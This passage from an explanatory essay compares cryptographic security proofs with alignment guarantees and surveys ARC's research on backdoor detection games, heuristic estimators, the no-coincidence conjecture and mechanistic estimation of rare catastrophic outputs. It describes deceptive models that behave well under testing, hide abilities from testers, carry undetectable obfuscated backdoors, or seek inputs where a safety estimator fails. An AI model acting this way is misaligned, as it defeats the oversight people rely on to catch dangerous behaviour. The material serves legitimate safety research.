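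The newer proofs also had a gap, because they didn't cover an attacker who inserts an extra message before encryption starts. The extra message throws off the receiver's packet count, which lets the attacker delete the first encrypted packet without either side noticing.

Christiano may well be right that it is easy to name things a proof leaves out, but it is much harder to know which omission is dangerous. In 2002, someone could have pointed out that the SSH proof ignored how packets arrive. Yet the attack came seven years after the proof, in 2009, and Albrecht and colleagues describe it as surprising as well as simple.

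Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, collect many more cases. A security proof needs a description of the system, a definition of the attacker, some assumptions and the proof itself, and they show how each can go wrong. In their Bluetooth example, the description was wrong. Yehuda Lindell published a proof in 2009 that one of Bluetooth's methods for connecting two devices was secure. Nine years later, Eli Biham and Lior Neumann broke that method.

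The two devices send each other points on a curve, each with coordinates x and y. Each device multiplies the point it receives by a secret number, which gives both the same key. To check that nobody has interfered, both devices display six digits and their owner confirms that the digits match. In Lindell's version the digits depended on the whole point, but in real Bluetooth they depended only on x. An attacker could therefore change y to zero in both messages without changing the digits. Multiplying such a point by an even number gives a key of zero, so the attacker knows the key when both secret numbers are even, which happens a quarter of the time.

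Checking Lindell's proof by computer wouldn't have revealed this, because the mismatch was between the theorem and the devices. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) similarly notes that machine-checked proofs remain highly sensitive to how the theorem is stated. Alignment theorems have the same weakness, since they describe a simplified version of training.

### When an assumption stops being true

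A cryptographic guarantee can also fail even when its proof is correct. A typical theorem shows that a scheme is secure if some mathematical problem, such as factoring large numbers, is hard. If the problem turns out to be easy, the theorem is still true but no longer shows that the scheme is secure.

AI has started to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes better attacks on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. According to *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*, the attack on HAWK still takes exponential time but roughly halves the bits of security. For a scheme that was supposed to take 2¹²⁸ steps to break, halving the bits leaves 2⁶⁴ steps, about 18 billion billion times fewer.

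On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that each company, while testing models it hadn't released, had discovered flaws in part of the cryptography that the internet relies on for security. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they were there long before anyone noticed them. The companies named no algorithms and kept their methods secret, so outsiders can't tell which assumptions failed, how badly, or whether any published proof depended on them. The companies say the public is in no immediate danger and the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected.

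A hardness assumption is a claim about what nobody can do, so it may stop being true as AI improves. Anthropic and OpenAI say that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. That is reasonable, but surviving past attempts is weaker evidence of security against an attacker much more capable than anyone who has tried so far. In the debate case, a model that can manipulate its training may also have a reason to hide that ability from its testers.

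Cryptographers can switch to newer standards that rely on different mathematics, and both companies have moved up their switch from several years away to the first half of 2027. Alignment researchers don't yet have even one method that survives the worst-case game.

### A list of assumptions to test

Developers who want to know whether a larger model is safe can go through the assumptions of a worst-case argument and ask which might no longer be true. Without such an argument, they have to test whatever situations they can think of, with no clear point at which to stop. Koblitz and Menezes criticize security proofs but value them partly because a proof rules out some attacks, so testers can concentrate on other attacks and on the assumptions. Similarly, the debate theorem gives researchers a reason to measure whether small errors change the answers to real questions.

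Someone also has to check that the list is complete. Buhl and colleagues include a claim that the long version of debate has no further problems, to be supported by evidence that people have searched hard enough for them. Open-ended testing is therefore needed again, as one item on the list, and after SSH and Bluetooth it seems to deserve a lot of effort. Koblitz and Menezes warn that a proof can discourage such testing, because people see little point in studying a system that someone has already proved secure.

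The most useful assumptions would be about quantities that researchers can measure. Christiano writes in *My research methodology* that he would be thrilled if an alignment method depended on a few such quantities, so that researchers could study how they change as models grow. In the example of the two reporters, the answers were honest for three generations and gave no warning of trouble, while the translator grew from 1 million bits to 10 million and then 100 million. If developers had been able to measure the translator's size, they could have predicted that it would reach the simulator's 1 billion bits in the fourth generation.

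## From failure stories to formal conjectures

You need a precise statement of a guarantee before you can list the assumptions behind it. The builder and breaker don't have one, since they argue in ordinary words about what a model knows and what training could plausibly produce. Since 2022, researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) have been trying to replace these arguments with mathematical statements that someone could prove or refute. The new statements are much clearer than the failure stories, but they also involve averages, not just worst cases.

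### A game with exact rules

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines a game about backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a program misbehave on a particular input, the trigger, and behave normally on almost all others. The paper uses backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates when there are signs that it is in training and stops when those signs are missing.

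The programs in the game take a string of n bits and answer 0 or 1, and both players know which class of programs they are allowed to use. A round has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, picks an allowed program f and a distribution D, which sets how likely each input is.
2. Chance picks the trigger, x*, from D.
3. The attacker picks a second allowed program, f*. It must differ from f on the trigger, but the chance that it differs on a random input from D can be at most ε.
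4. A coin toss decides whether the defender gets f with a random input or f* with the trigger. She can read the program's full code and run it on random inputs, and she has to say which of the two she got.

A class of programs is defendable if the defender has a strategy that wins almost every time against any attacker. In the analogy, f represents a cooperative model, f* a deceptive one, and D the training data, while the defender's task corresponds to monitoring the model as people use it. The defender gets a particular input to judge because the task can be hopeless without one. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues showed how to plant backdoors that nobody can efficiently detect from the model alone.

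The game assumes the worst about everything except the trigger, which is drawn at random after the attacker chooses f. This order matters. Suppose each allowed program outputs 1 on exactly one input. If the attacker knew the trigger before choosing f, he could make f output 1 on the trigger and f* output 1 on some other input. Whether she was given f or f*, the defender would almost always see a program that outputs 1 on a random input, and an unrelated input on which it outputs 0, so she could only guess.

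### When the defender can win

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends on the class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the allowed programs can label in every possible way. For example, programs that answer 1 on a single interval of the number line and 0 elsewhere have a VC dimension of 2, because they can label two points in all four ways but can't label three points 1, 0, 1 in order. If the VC dimension is d, the defender's chance of losing is roughly proportional to dε, up to a maximum of 50%, which is her chance of losing if she guesses. So she wins reliably only if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

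She takes a random sample of the program's answers, uses it to predict the answer on the input she was given, and becomes suspicious if the program disagrees. Since f* rarely differs from f, a sample that isn't too large will probably contain none of the altered answers, and she will predict what f would have answered. She repeats this with fresh samples and takes the majority verdict. If d is 100 and ε is one in a million, she can use samples of 200,000 inputs. More than 80% of these samples will contain no altered answer, and the proof shows that she has about a 99.8% chance of winning.

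That prediction method takes exponential time. A defender who has to be efficient can still win whenever the class can be learned efficiently from examples, and in some cases when it can't. But Christiano and colleagues assume that a similar learning process produced the deceptive model, so they find defences based on learning unsatisfying for alignment.

They prefer a defence that works for decision trees. A decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time, using each bit to choose the next, until it outputs 0 or 1. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 endpoints, all inputs are equally likely, and ε is below 1 in 2⁶⁰. If f and f* disagree on the trigger, they also disagree on every input that matches the trigger on the bits either tree read. Such inputs can make up at most a fraction ε of all inputs, so the two trees must read more than 60 bits of the trigger between them, and at least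 one must read more than 30.

f reads more than 30 bits on fewer than one in a million random inputs. A path that long is a strong sign of f*, so the defender only has to run the program once and count the bits it reads. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses how the program reached its answer and ignores its answers on other inputs.

### How obfuscation defeats the defender

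Other programs are harder to inspect. Thomas Read found a formula with a backdoor on a single input. When the formula runs on random inputs, every step receives each combination of values at least one-eighth of the time. A defender who looks for steps with unusual inputs would therefore find nothing, though she could expose the backdoor by rewriting the formula. Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient strategy works for general circuits, assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse and that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. Most cryptographers believe both assumptions.

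An indistinguishability obfuscator is an efficient program that rewrites other programs without changing their answers. If two programs of the same size always give the same answers, nobody can efficiently tell which of them a rewritten version came from. In 2021, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai built an obfuscator whose security rests on well-studied assumptions.

The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, whose answers look like coin tosses to anyone without its secret key, K. He obfuscates a program that computes this function and uses the result as f. Once he learns the trigger, he makes a "punctured" key, which gives the right answer on every other input but reveals nothing useful about the answer on the trigger. To make f*, he obfuscates a program that has the wrong answer for the trigger written into it and uses the punctured key on every other input.

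To see why the defender can't tell f from f*, imagine a third program, g. It is the same as f*, except that it has the right answer for the trigger written into it.

- f and g give the same answer on every input, so the obfuscation hides the difference between them.
- g and f* differ only in one stored bit. To someone who has the punctured key but not K, the right value of that bit looks like a coin toss, so she can't tell whether the attacker has flipped it.

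Even with the complete code, an efficient defender can do only negligibly better than guessing. This is a counterexample in the breaker's sense, but nobody has to judge whether it is plausible. A sceptic can check the proof or attack one of the two assumptions.

### Why ARC plans to watch training

The theorem doesn't show that real networks hide backdoors this way. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, though a trained network could easily be obfuscated in the looser sense that nobody can work out what it does. The analogy is also flawed in the defender's favour, because the attacker in the game has to cope with a random trigger and a deceptive model need not.

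The proof suggests that the original key K would help, because anyone who had it could calculate the right answer on the trigger and see that f* gets it wrong. The attacker used K to build the program, but the finished code doesn't contain it. Developers are better placed than the defender because they run the training and can record every step.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore plans to watch training and note new structures as they appear in the weights, instead of trying to decipher a finished network. ARC believes this is necessary for building probes that hold up against an adversary, but nobody has proved that it is enough. The theorem rules out a general, efficient defence that relies on finished code, and a complete record of training might still be too hard to interpret.

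### Arguments weaker than proofs

Someone monitoring a network's training needs a way to record what they learn. A proof about the network's behaviour would be ideal but is usually infeasible. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) look for something weaker, which they call a heuristic argument. Its main rule is to treat two quantities as independent when nothing is known about how they are related, and so to estimate the average of their product as the product of their averages.

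Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Near 10,000, about one number in nine is prime. If you know nothing else, you multiply the two probabilities and guess that x and x + 2 are both prime about one time in 85. So you expect roughly one pair between 10,000 and 10,100. There are four, which is high but could easily be luck.

The bigger risk is that the two events are related. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many primes x for which x + 1 is also prime. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Once someone points this out, you revise your estimate. For twin primes, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%, but without a proof you can't rule out another correction that changes it completely.

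Christiano, Neyman and Xu want a program that can reason like this. Their "heuristic estimator" would take a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and return a best guess. It would always give a number and change it when someone adds a relevant argument, whereas a proof checker gives no answer until it gets a complete proof.

They list six properties that a good estimator should have. For example, its guess for a sum should equal the sum of its guesses for the parts, and repeating an argument shouldn't change its answer. The first of these rules out some natural ideas. Suppose an estimator accepts only proofs that a quantity lies between two limits, and guesses the midpoint. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, and suppose nobody can prove anything else about them. The estimator guesses 1/2 for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B), for a total of 2. But exactly one of the four products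 is 1 and the others are 0, so the true total is 1.

In 2022 the researchers knew of no estimator with all six properties. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) develops a further requirement, that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. The researchers don't expect every valid argument to improve an estimate. An argument might include one correction and leave out another that would cancel it, so whoever chooses the arguments has some influence over the answer.

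There is some evidence that this kind of reasoning applies widely. Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously because they judged their own arguments without a formal standard.

### Do surprising facts always have reasons?

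If a network could be dangerous by chance, with nothing in its structure to explain why, no heuristic argument would reveal the danger. ARC's approach therefore depends on what the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle, which holds that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For instance, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of 10%, you would expect someone to be able to explain why, even without a proof.

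The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) contains an exact version for reversible circuits with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. A reversible circuit never turns two different inputs into the same output. The "coincidence" is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. In a circuit that scrambles its inputs thoroughly, each of these has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so you would expect about 1,024 such outputs. The chance of getting none is less than one in 10⁴⁴⁰. But some circuits produce none for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the ten zeros at the end into ones.

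ARC conjectures that there is an efficient program, the verifier, that takes a circuit and a short piece of advice and either accepts or rejects, such that:

- for every circuit with the property, some advice makes the verifier accept;
- for 99% of random circuits, no advice does.

The advice serves as the explanation. ARC first considered a simpler property, that a circuit outputs 1 on every input. But then a verifier wouldn't need an explanation, because it could try a few random inputs and accept if all the outputs were 1.

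The first condition is a worst-case demand because it covers every circuit with the property. The second, the 99% condition, is much milder. If the verifier had to reject every circuit that lacks the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that whenever a puzzle of a very general kind has no solution, there is a short proof of that. Neither ARC's researchers nor most complexity theorists believe that NP = coNP. Under the 99% condition, the verifier can accept any circuit whose structure might explain the property. For example, it might accept a circuit that leaves the first third of its bits alone and scrambles the rest, although such a circuit has roughly a 37% chance of having the property.

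Nobody seems to have published a proof or disproof of the conjecture by the end of 2026. ARC thinks the conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by pure luck. A disproof by counterexample is also awkward, because anyone who shows that a particular circuit has the property has given a reason why it does. Neyman points out that someone could still prove that every verifier misses some circuit, without saying which one. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) adds that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself.

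Many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false, according to the discussion under *A computational no-coincidence principle*. Sceptics of the 2021 programme had no claim this definite to dispute. ARC takes the possibility that the conjecture is false seriously, since its confidence in its overall agenda rests partly on it. If the conjecture is false, ARC says it may stop believing that networks can be explained in the way it needs, and change direction.

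### The matching sampling principle

Even if explanations exist, researchers still have to specify what they should be useful for. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) settled on a practical test, set out in *Competing with sampling*. An explanation should let you estimate a network's average output at least as well as you could by running it on random inputs.

The test is relevant to safety because ARC wants to average the marks of a detector that would label each of a model's outputs as catastrophic (1) or not (0). The average mark is the probability of a catastrophe, and developers could train the model to lower it. But if catastrophes are very rare, random inputs won't produce any.

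ARC gives an example of how an explanation would help. Suppose that, by studying the detector, you find that it outputs 1 only when three separate conditions are all true, and that each is true for one input in a million. Suppose you also know from the structure of the model that the conditions are independent. Then the probability of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

To find this by waiting for catastrophes, you would need about 10¹⁸ samples. If you estimate each condition separately, you need about a million samples for each, or 3 million in total. At a million samples a second, that is three seconds instead of about 32,000 years. (A million samples would contain each condition only about once on average, so in practice you would want more.)

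Nearly all of the saving comes from knowing that the conditions are independent. If they were always true together, the real probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. An explanation that misses a connection like this could make a dangerous model look extremely safe.

The matching sampling principle (MSP) is ARC's conjecture that a good enough explanation always exists. Its first version uses these symbols:

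- M is the network's architecture, or layout, and θ is its weights.
- x is a random input, and M(θ, x) is the output, a number.
- π is the explanation.
- ε is the tolerance. A smaller ε means a more accurate estimate and more time to make it.
- G is the estimator, an algorithm that takes θ, π and ε and returns a guess at the average of M(θ, x) over all inputs.

For every architecture M there should be an estimator G such that, for all weights θ, there is an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, for which three things are true at every tolerance ε:

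1. G runs in time of order Time(M)/ε², where Time(M) is the time it takes to run the network once.
2. The squared error of G's guess is at most ε² × Var(M), where Var(M) is the variance of the network's output over random inputs.
3. G is mechanistic.

The first two conditions come from sampling. If you run the network on 1/ε² random inputs and average the outputs, the time is roughly proportional to 1/ε² and the expected squared error is on the order of ε². With ε = 0.01, you run the network 10,000 times. If it outputs 0 and 1 equally often, the variance is 0.25, so the expected squared error is about 0.000025 and the estimate is typically off by about 0.005.

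### What a mechanistic estimator may conclude

The third condition excludes sampling. Suppose an explanation gives some reason to expect an average output of 0 but nothing else useful. An estimator tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, and the network outputs 1 every time. If the estimator relied on sampling, it would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator gives 100/2ⁿ, or about 0.0001 if n is 20. It counts the 100 outputs it has checked and keeps its original estimate of 0 for the rest, because nothing in the explanation connects them to the ones it checked.

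This looks perverse, and if the network does output 1 every time, the estimator's answer is badly wrong. ARC replies that there must then be a short explanation of why it does, and that the estimator should be given that explanation. The rule is this strict because a deceptive model behaves well on the inputs people check, and an estimator that never generalises from those inputs can't be misled by that good behaviour.

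Another of ARC's examples shows why ARC hopes only to match sampling in general. A circuit takes 100 bits and outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, although a simple argument suggests 50%. Only the first 10 bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. If the explanation identifies these bits, the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer. Sampling would take about 10,000 runs just to detect the difference from 50%.

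If there is time for only 512 runs, the estimator checks half of the combinations and guesses 50% for the rest. Its expected squared error is then about a quarter of that from 512 random samples. The improvement is much smaller than in the example with three conditions, because here the remaining uncertainty has no structure to exploit. ARC expects trained networks to have a lot of structure, and hopes that an estimator that at least matches sampling on every network will do far better on trained ones.

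### Stopping the explanation from stating the answer

The first version of the MSP is flawed because an explanation could consist of only the correct average. The estimator would copy that number and meet the first two conditions perfectly without anyone having understood the network.

To fix this, ARC gives the network a second input, c, called the context, and chooses it at random after the explanation is fixed. The estimator then has to work out the average output for that context. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ contexts, while the explanation of a network with a trillion weights can hold only trillions of numbers. A list of answers would cover almost none of the contexts, so the explanation has to contain something more general.

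With this change, the second condition becomes

average of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − m(c))² ≤ ε² × average of v(c)

where m(c) and v(c) are the mean and variance of the network's output in context c, and both averages are over random contexts. The rest of the statement stays the same. This is the version that ARC stands behind.

The Alignment Research Center couldn't require a good estimate in every context c. A network might run c as a computer program, and then the estimator would have to predict what any program does. The explanation wouldn't help, because it would have been written before anyone knew which program c would be.

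### Finding the explanation during training

The MSP, as stated so far, implies only that a good explanation exists. The backdoor game shows why this isn't enough. The obfuscated program f* has a very short explanation, the key K and the trigger, but someone given f* has no efficient way to find it.

So ARC has a second version, called "train and explain". Let T be a training algorithm that turns a random seed s into weights θ. The seed covers every random choice in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. For every T there should be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into an explanation π. E's running time should be at most proportional to T's. The error only has to be small on average over contexts and seeds.

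Because E has the seed, it can follow each step of T and build the explanation while training builds the network. If T were the attacker in the backdoor game, E would have access to T's choice of K.

If explaining a network takes as long as training it, the total time doubles. ARC considers this a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe, and it is far closer to the 1.01 times that Christiano hoped for in 2021 than to the 101 times that worried him. But the conjecture only requires the explaining time to be "at most proportional" to the training time. This allows any fixed multiple, so an explaining algorithm that took 100 times as long as training would also qualify.

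The estimator G also has to rely on the explanation without always being able to check it. Suppose a training algorithm tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. E can detect this and include it in the explanation, but it can't give G a quick way to check it. ARC accepts this because train and explain already requires G's estimates to be accurate on average over the randomness of training, whether or not G can check the explanation. If G had to be able to check everything, ARC would allow it more time by a factor of the size of θ, which is a trillion for a network with a trillion weights.

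### Where the worst case went

Each of these statements mixes the two standards, and it's easy to lose track of which parts have to hold in every case.

| Statement | Must hold for every | Random, or only on average |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor game | attacker, including his choice of f, D and f* | the trigger |
| No-coincidence conjecture | circuit with the property | the circuits that the verifier must reject |
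| MSP, main version | architecture, set of weights and tolerance | contexts |
| MSP, train and explain | architecture, training algorithm and tolerance | contexts and seeds |
| MSP, average case | architecture and tolerance | weights |

In the main version of the MSP, "for all weights" is a full worst-case demand that covers even networks an adversary has designed to be as misleading as possible, though the estimator is also given the most helpful explanation that exists. Train and explain is weaker because it allows the estimator to be badly wrong about some networks, as long as training rarely produces them. The last row is weaker still, and ARC has made the most progress there. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) prove their main theorems for the average over random weights, so the theorems don't cover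 the trained networks that alignment is about.

Averaging over contexts could hide rare but large errors. Suppose outputs are 0 or 1, the average variance is 0.04, and ε is 0.01. The average squared error can then be as high as 0.000004, so an estimator could be almost exact nearly everywhere and still report a probability of 0 instead of 1 in four contexts out of a million. An AI that searches for contexts where the estimator fails could find those four, just as the planner in the earlier example found the plans that its checker wrongly passed.

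ARC responds by treating anything somebody has selected as part of what needs explaining. Wu and colleagues conjecture that a mechanistic method can match any other way of estimating if it has access to the process that trained or selected the parameters. If an AI picked the contexts, the estimator would need a record of how the AI picked them. This would keep the averages for things that really are random, but it assumes developers can obtain such a record.

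The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also hopes to turn worst-case problems into average-case ones. An unusual set of weights may be a typical result of some process, and if the explanation describes that process, the estimator can treat the weights as a random draw from it. AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, is an example. Its weights look nothing like random ones, but the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce them. ARC admits that its ideas here are half-baked and that it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case.

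The most important gap is that ARC still hasn't defined "mechanistic". ARC usually explains it as meaning that an estimator must never rely on unobserved behaviour resembling observed behaviour, in the whole network or any part of it. The estimator may still check randomly chosen inputs, as long as it doesn't generalise from them. ARC says its researchers have strong enough opinions about what counts as mechanistic to guide their work, so they rely on their own judgement, much as they did in 2021 about what a model "knows".

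Without the third condition, that the estimator be mechanistic, ordinary sampling would satisfy the MSP, at least on average over its random choices, and there would be nothing left to prove. ARC can still make progress on particular kinds of network without a definition of "mechanistic", because people can look at a specific algorithm and agree that it doesn't rely on sampling. But to refute the MSP, someone would have to show that some architecture has no working mechanistic estimator, and nobody can prove that without defining which algorithms count as mechanistic.

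## What ARC's estimators can and cannot do so far

The matching sampling principle (MSP) covers every kind of network, but researchers have to test it on one kind at a time. By late 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had mechanistic estimators that could at least match sampling for several random mathematical problems and for wide networks with random weights. The only trained networks for which it had such estimators were models whose weights would all fit on a page.

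### Rare outputs of small language models

ARC's researchers started with trained models, before they had stated the MSP. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used three small language models with one, two and four layers. They fed the models eight kinds of random text, such as English words and bits of Python code, and estimated how often each model would pick a particular next token (a word or part of a word). The tokens had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times. With so few runs, plain sampling usually wouldn't produce the token even once, so it couldn't be used to distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a billion.

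To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. A one-in-a-billion token would come up only about four times in that many inputs, so the measured probabilities of the rarest tokens are a bit uncertain.

Importance sampling, one of two families of methods ARC tried, changes the inputs to make the rare token more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose the token appears for one in ten of the new inputs, and the inputs that produce it are 100,000 times more common than they were originally. The original probability is then 1/10 divided by 100,000, or one in a million.

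Activation extrapolation is closer to what ARC wants. Its main version splits the model's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent, so it can pair the first part from any run with the second part from any other. This turns 65,536 real runs into about 4.3 billion imaginary ones. If the model produces the token exactly when both parts are extreme, and each part is extreme in one run in 10,000, about 43 of the imaginary runs will produce it. The resulting estimate is one in 100 million, which is right if the parts are in fact independent.

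Importance sampling and extrapolation both beat plain sampling on the models Wu and Hilton tested, but importance sampling tended to do better. They remained interested in extrapolation, with good reason, because importance sampling has to find an actual input that produces the rare output. If a deceptive model misbehaves only when given a signal that nobody can find, importance sampling will probably miss the misbehavior.

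Other researchers have continued to work on trained models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses adaptive sampling among a model's internal states and contrasts this approach with ARC's later guarantees for random networks. Its method still relies on sampling, so it isn't the kind of estimator the MSP requires.

### Products of random factors

ARC then turned to problems that involve no training. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers several problems in which you have to average a product of many simple random factors:

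- Halfspaces. A plane through the origin divides all directions into two halves. Given many random planes, and a chosen side of each, what share of directions lies on the chosen side of every one? With two planes the answer is 1/4 if the arrows marking the chosen sides are at right angles, but 1/3 if they are 60° apart.
- Random formulas. A clause such as "A or B or not C" rules out one of the eight ways to make A, B and C true or false. Given many random clauses, what share of all assignments satisfies every one? Multiplying by 7/8 for each clause gives a first guess, but clauses that share letters aren't independent.
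- Permanents. Take a square table of numbers, choose one entry from each row and column, and multiply them. The permanent is the total of these products over all possible choices.

The estimators multiply in one factor at a time and simplify the result after each step to keep it from growing too large. For halfspaces, they replace the product so far with the closest polynomial of a limited degree. In 100 dimensions, with a time budget equal to that of 10,000 samples, the limit is degree 2. After the last factor, they calculate the polynomial's average exactly.

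ARC's estimators roughly match or beat sampling for halfspaces and random formulas, ignoring logarithmic factors. They compare less favorably with sampling for permanents of tables of 0s and 1s.

Beating sampling doesn't always require much understanding. If the entries are 1 and −1 instead, the products are uncorrelated and average zero over random tables. For a 20-by-20 table, an estimator that always answers 0 then has a smaller expected squared error than a sampler that has tried fewer than about 2.4 quintillion products.

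These results are averages over random planes, clauses or tables. One method comes slightly closer to the worst case by breaking the factors into simple components and letting an adversary choose the size of each component, as long as its sign is random. ARC has no general solution for planes drawn from an arbitrary bell-shaped distribution or chosen by a learning algorithm.

### Wide networks with random weights

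The best results so far are for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), one of the simplest kinds of neural network. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and usually replaces a negative total with zero. Wu and colleagues estimate a network's average output over inputs drawn at random from a bell curve. Their algorithm computes the estimate from that network's weights, without running the network.

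ARC's estimators use cumulant propagation. Cumulants are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages. Second-order cumulants are variances, which measure how spread out each quantity is, and covariances, which measure how two quantities vary together. Higher-order cumulants are all zero for a bell curve, so they describe how a distribution differs from one.

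A network with three neurons shows how this works. Neuron A computes 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, neuron B computes 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂, and neuron C subtracts B's output from A's. All three replace negative results with zero. To estimate C's average output:

1. Start with the inputs, which are independent and have average 0 and variance 1.
2. Apply the weights of A and B. Both totals have average 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.96. This step is exact.
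3. Replace negative totals with zero. The outputs of A and B now have average 0.399, variance 0.341 and covariance 0.322.
4. Subtract. C's total has average 0 and variance 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.322 = 0.038.
5. Treat C's total as a bell curve and replace its negative values with zero. The average is then about 0.077.

The true answer is about 0.056, and the estimate differs because C's total isn't exactly a bell curve. But an estimator that ignored the covariance would have given 0.33. Including higher-order cumulants would correct more of the error. The approximation also improves in wide networks, where each total combines hundreds of neurons and is much closer to a bell curve.

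Wu and colleagues had to add two adjustments to this, because without them the algorithm's error stopped falling as the networks got wider. In a network with 256 neurons per layer, the covariance between two different neurons is typically around 1/16, so its higher powers shrink quickly and the algorithm can drop them. But a neuron's covariance with itself doesn't shrink with width. The algorithm therefore handles cumulants in which a neuron appears more than once differently, and sometimes tracks one extra total.

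For a fixed number of layers, they prove that their best algorithm reaches a given accuracy faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the width, provided the required accuracy is high enough. The proof covers neurons that apply a polynomial, but the experiments used the usual neurons, which replace negative totals with zero. With 256 neurons per layer and the same amount of arithmetic, the squared error was around 1,000 times lower than sampling's for two hidden layers and roughly 10 to 100 times lower for four.

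With eight layers, the algorithm did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows at most like (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of layers, n the width and K the highest order tracked. If so, doubling the depth could multiply the error by 16 when K is 4.

The algorithm did especially well on rare events. In one test, the researchers estimated how often a value inside the network would exceed a high threshold, using about as much arithmetic as running 5,695 samples. With that much computation, sampling is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than one in 5,695. Their algorithm had an error of under 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, and it beat every other method they tried for events up to nearly 10,000 times rarer.

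ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithms are often slower than sampling on real hardware, because nobody has seriously tried to optimise them for it. That seems fixable. A more basic problem is that the algorithms are designed for networks with random weights, while the networks people use are trained.

### Networks that training has changed

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, since every network starts out random. The inductive step would update the estimator each time training changes the weights, and ARC expects this to be much harder.

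Training can create patterns that low-order cumulants miss. Suppose three quantities are each 1 or −1. Two are independent coin tosses, and the third is their product. Each averages 0 and no two are correlated, so an estimator that tracks only pairs would estimate that the product of all three averages 0, but that product is always 1. The algorithm can safely ignore most patterns like this in a random network, but in a trained network, such a pattern may exist because it is useful.

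One experiment already shows a small sign of this problem. Wu and colleagues trained a small network to copy a random one, using their estimates in place of samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because their estimates have good guarantees only for random weights.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes an attempt to build an estimator for a network with one very wide hidden layer. The weights into that layer are random, but the weights out of it can take any values, including those produced by training. The estimator therefore has to handle the worst case only for the outgoing weights.

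ARC's researchers don't expect cumulant propagation to work here. They instead approximate the network as a polynomial and arrange its coefficients in large tables. The estimator gets these tables as advice, and ARC believes a second algorithm could learn them while training runs. The estimator must then sum an infinite series built from the tables. It has enough time to do this by brute force if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input. For less extreme sizes, ARC had made partial progress but didn't have a complete method.

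Another way to test the idea is on the smallest possible trained networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters (weights), trained on simple tasks. ARC has worked longest on models that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest. To explain such a model, in ARC's sense, you have to estimate its accuracy from its weights.

The smallest model that ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters. It takes two numbers, and its output depends on which side of a boundary the pair falls. From the weights, ARC's researchers worked out that this boundary nearly coincides with the line where the two numbers are equal, and that the model should be wrong on about one input in 13,000. This matches the measured error rate. Estimating that rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

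ARC also has a stricter test of full understanding, called surprise accounting, which adds up in bits the lucky facts an explanation relies on. In the 10-parameter model, ARC checked the signs and sizes of some weights (14 bits), compared pairs of coefficients (4 bits), and found that two other pairs were almost exactly equal (22 bits), for a total of 40 bits. ARC thinks it plausible that training had to do about 40 bits of selection to find the model, in which case nothing remains to be explained.

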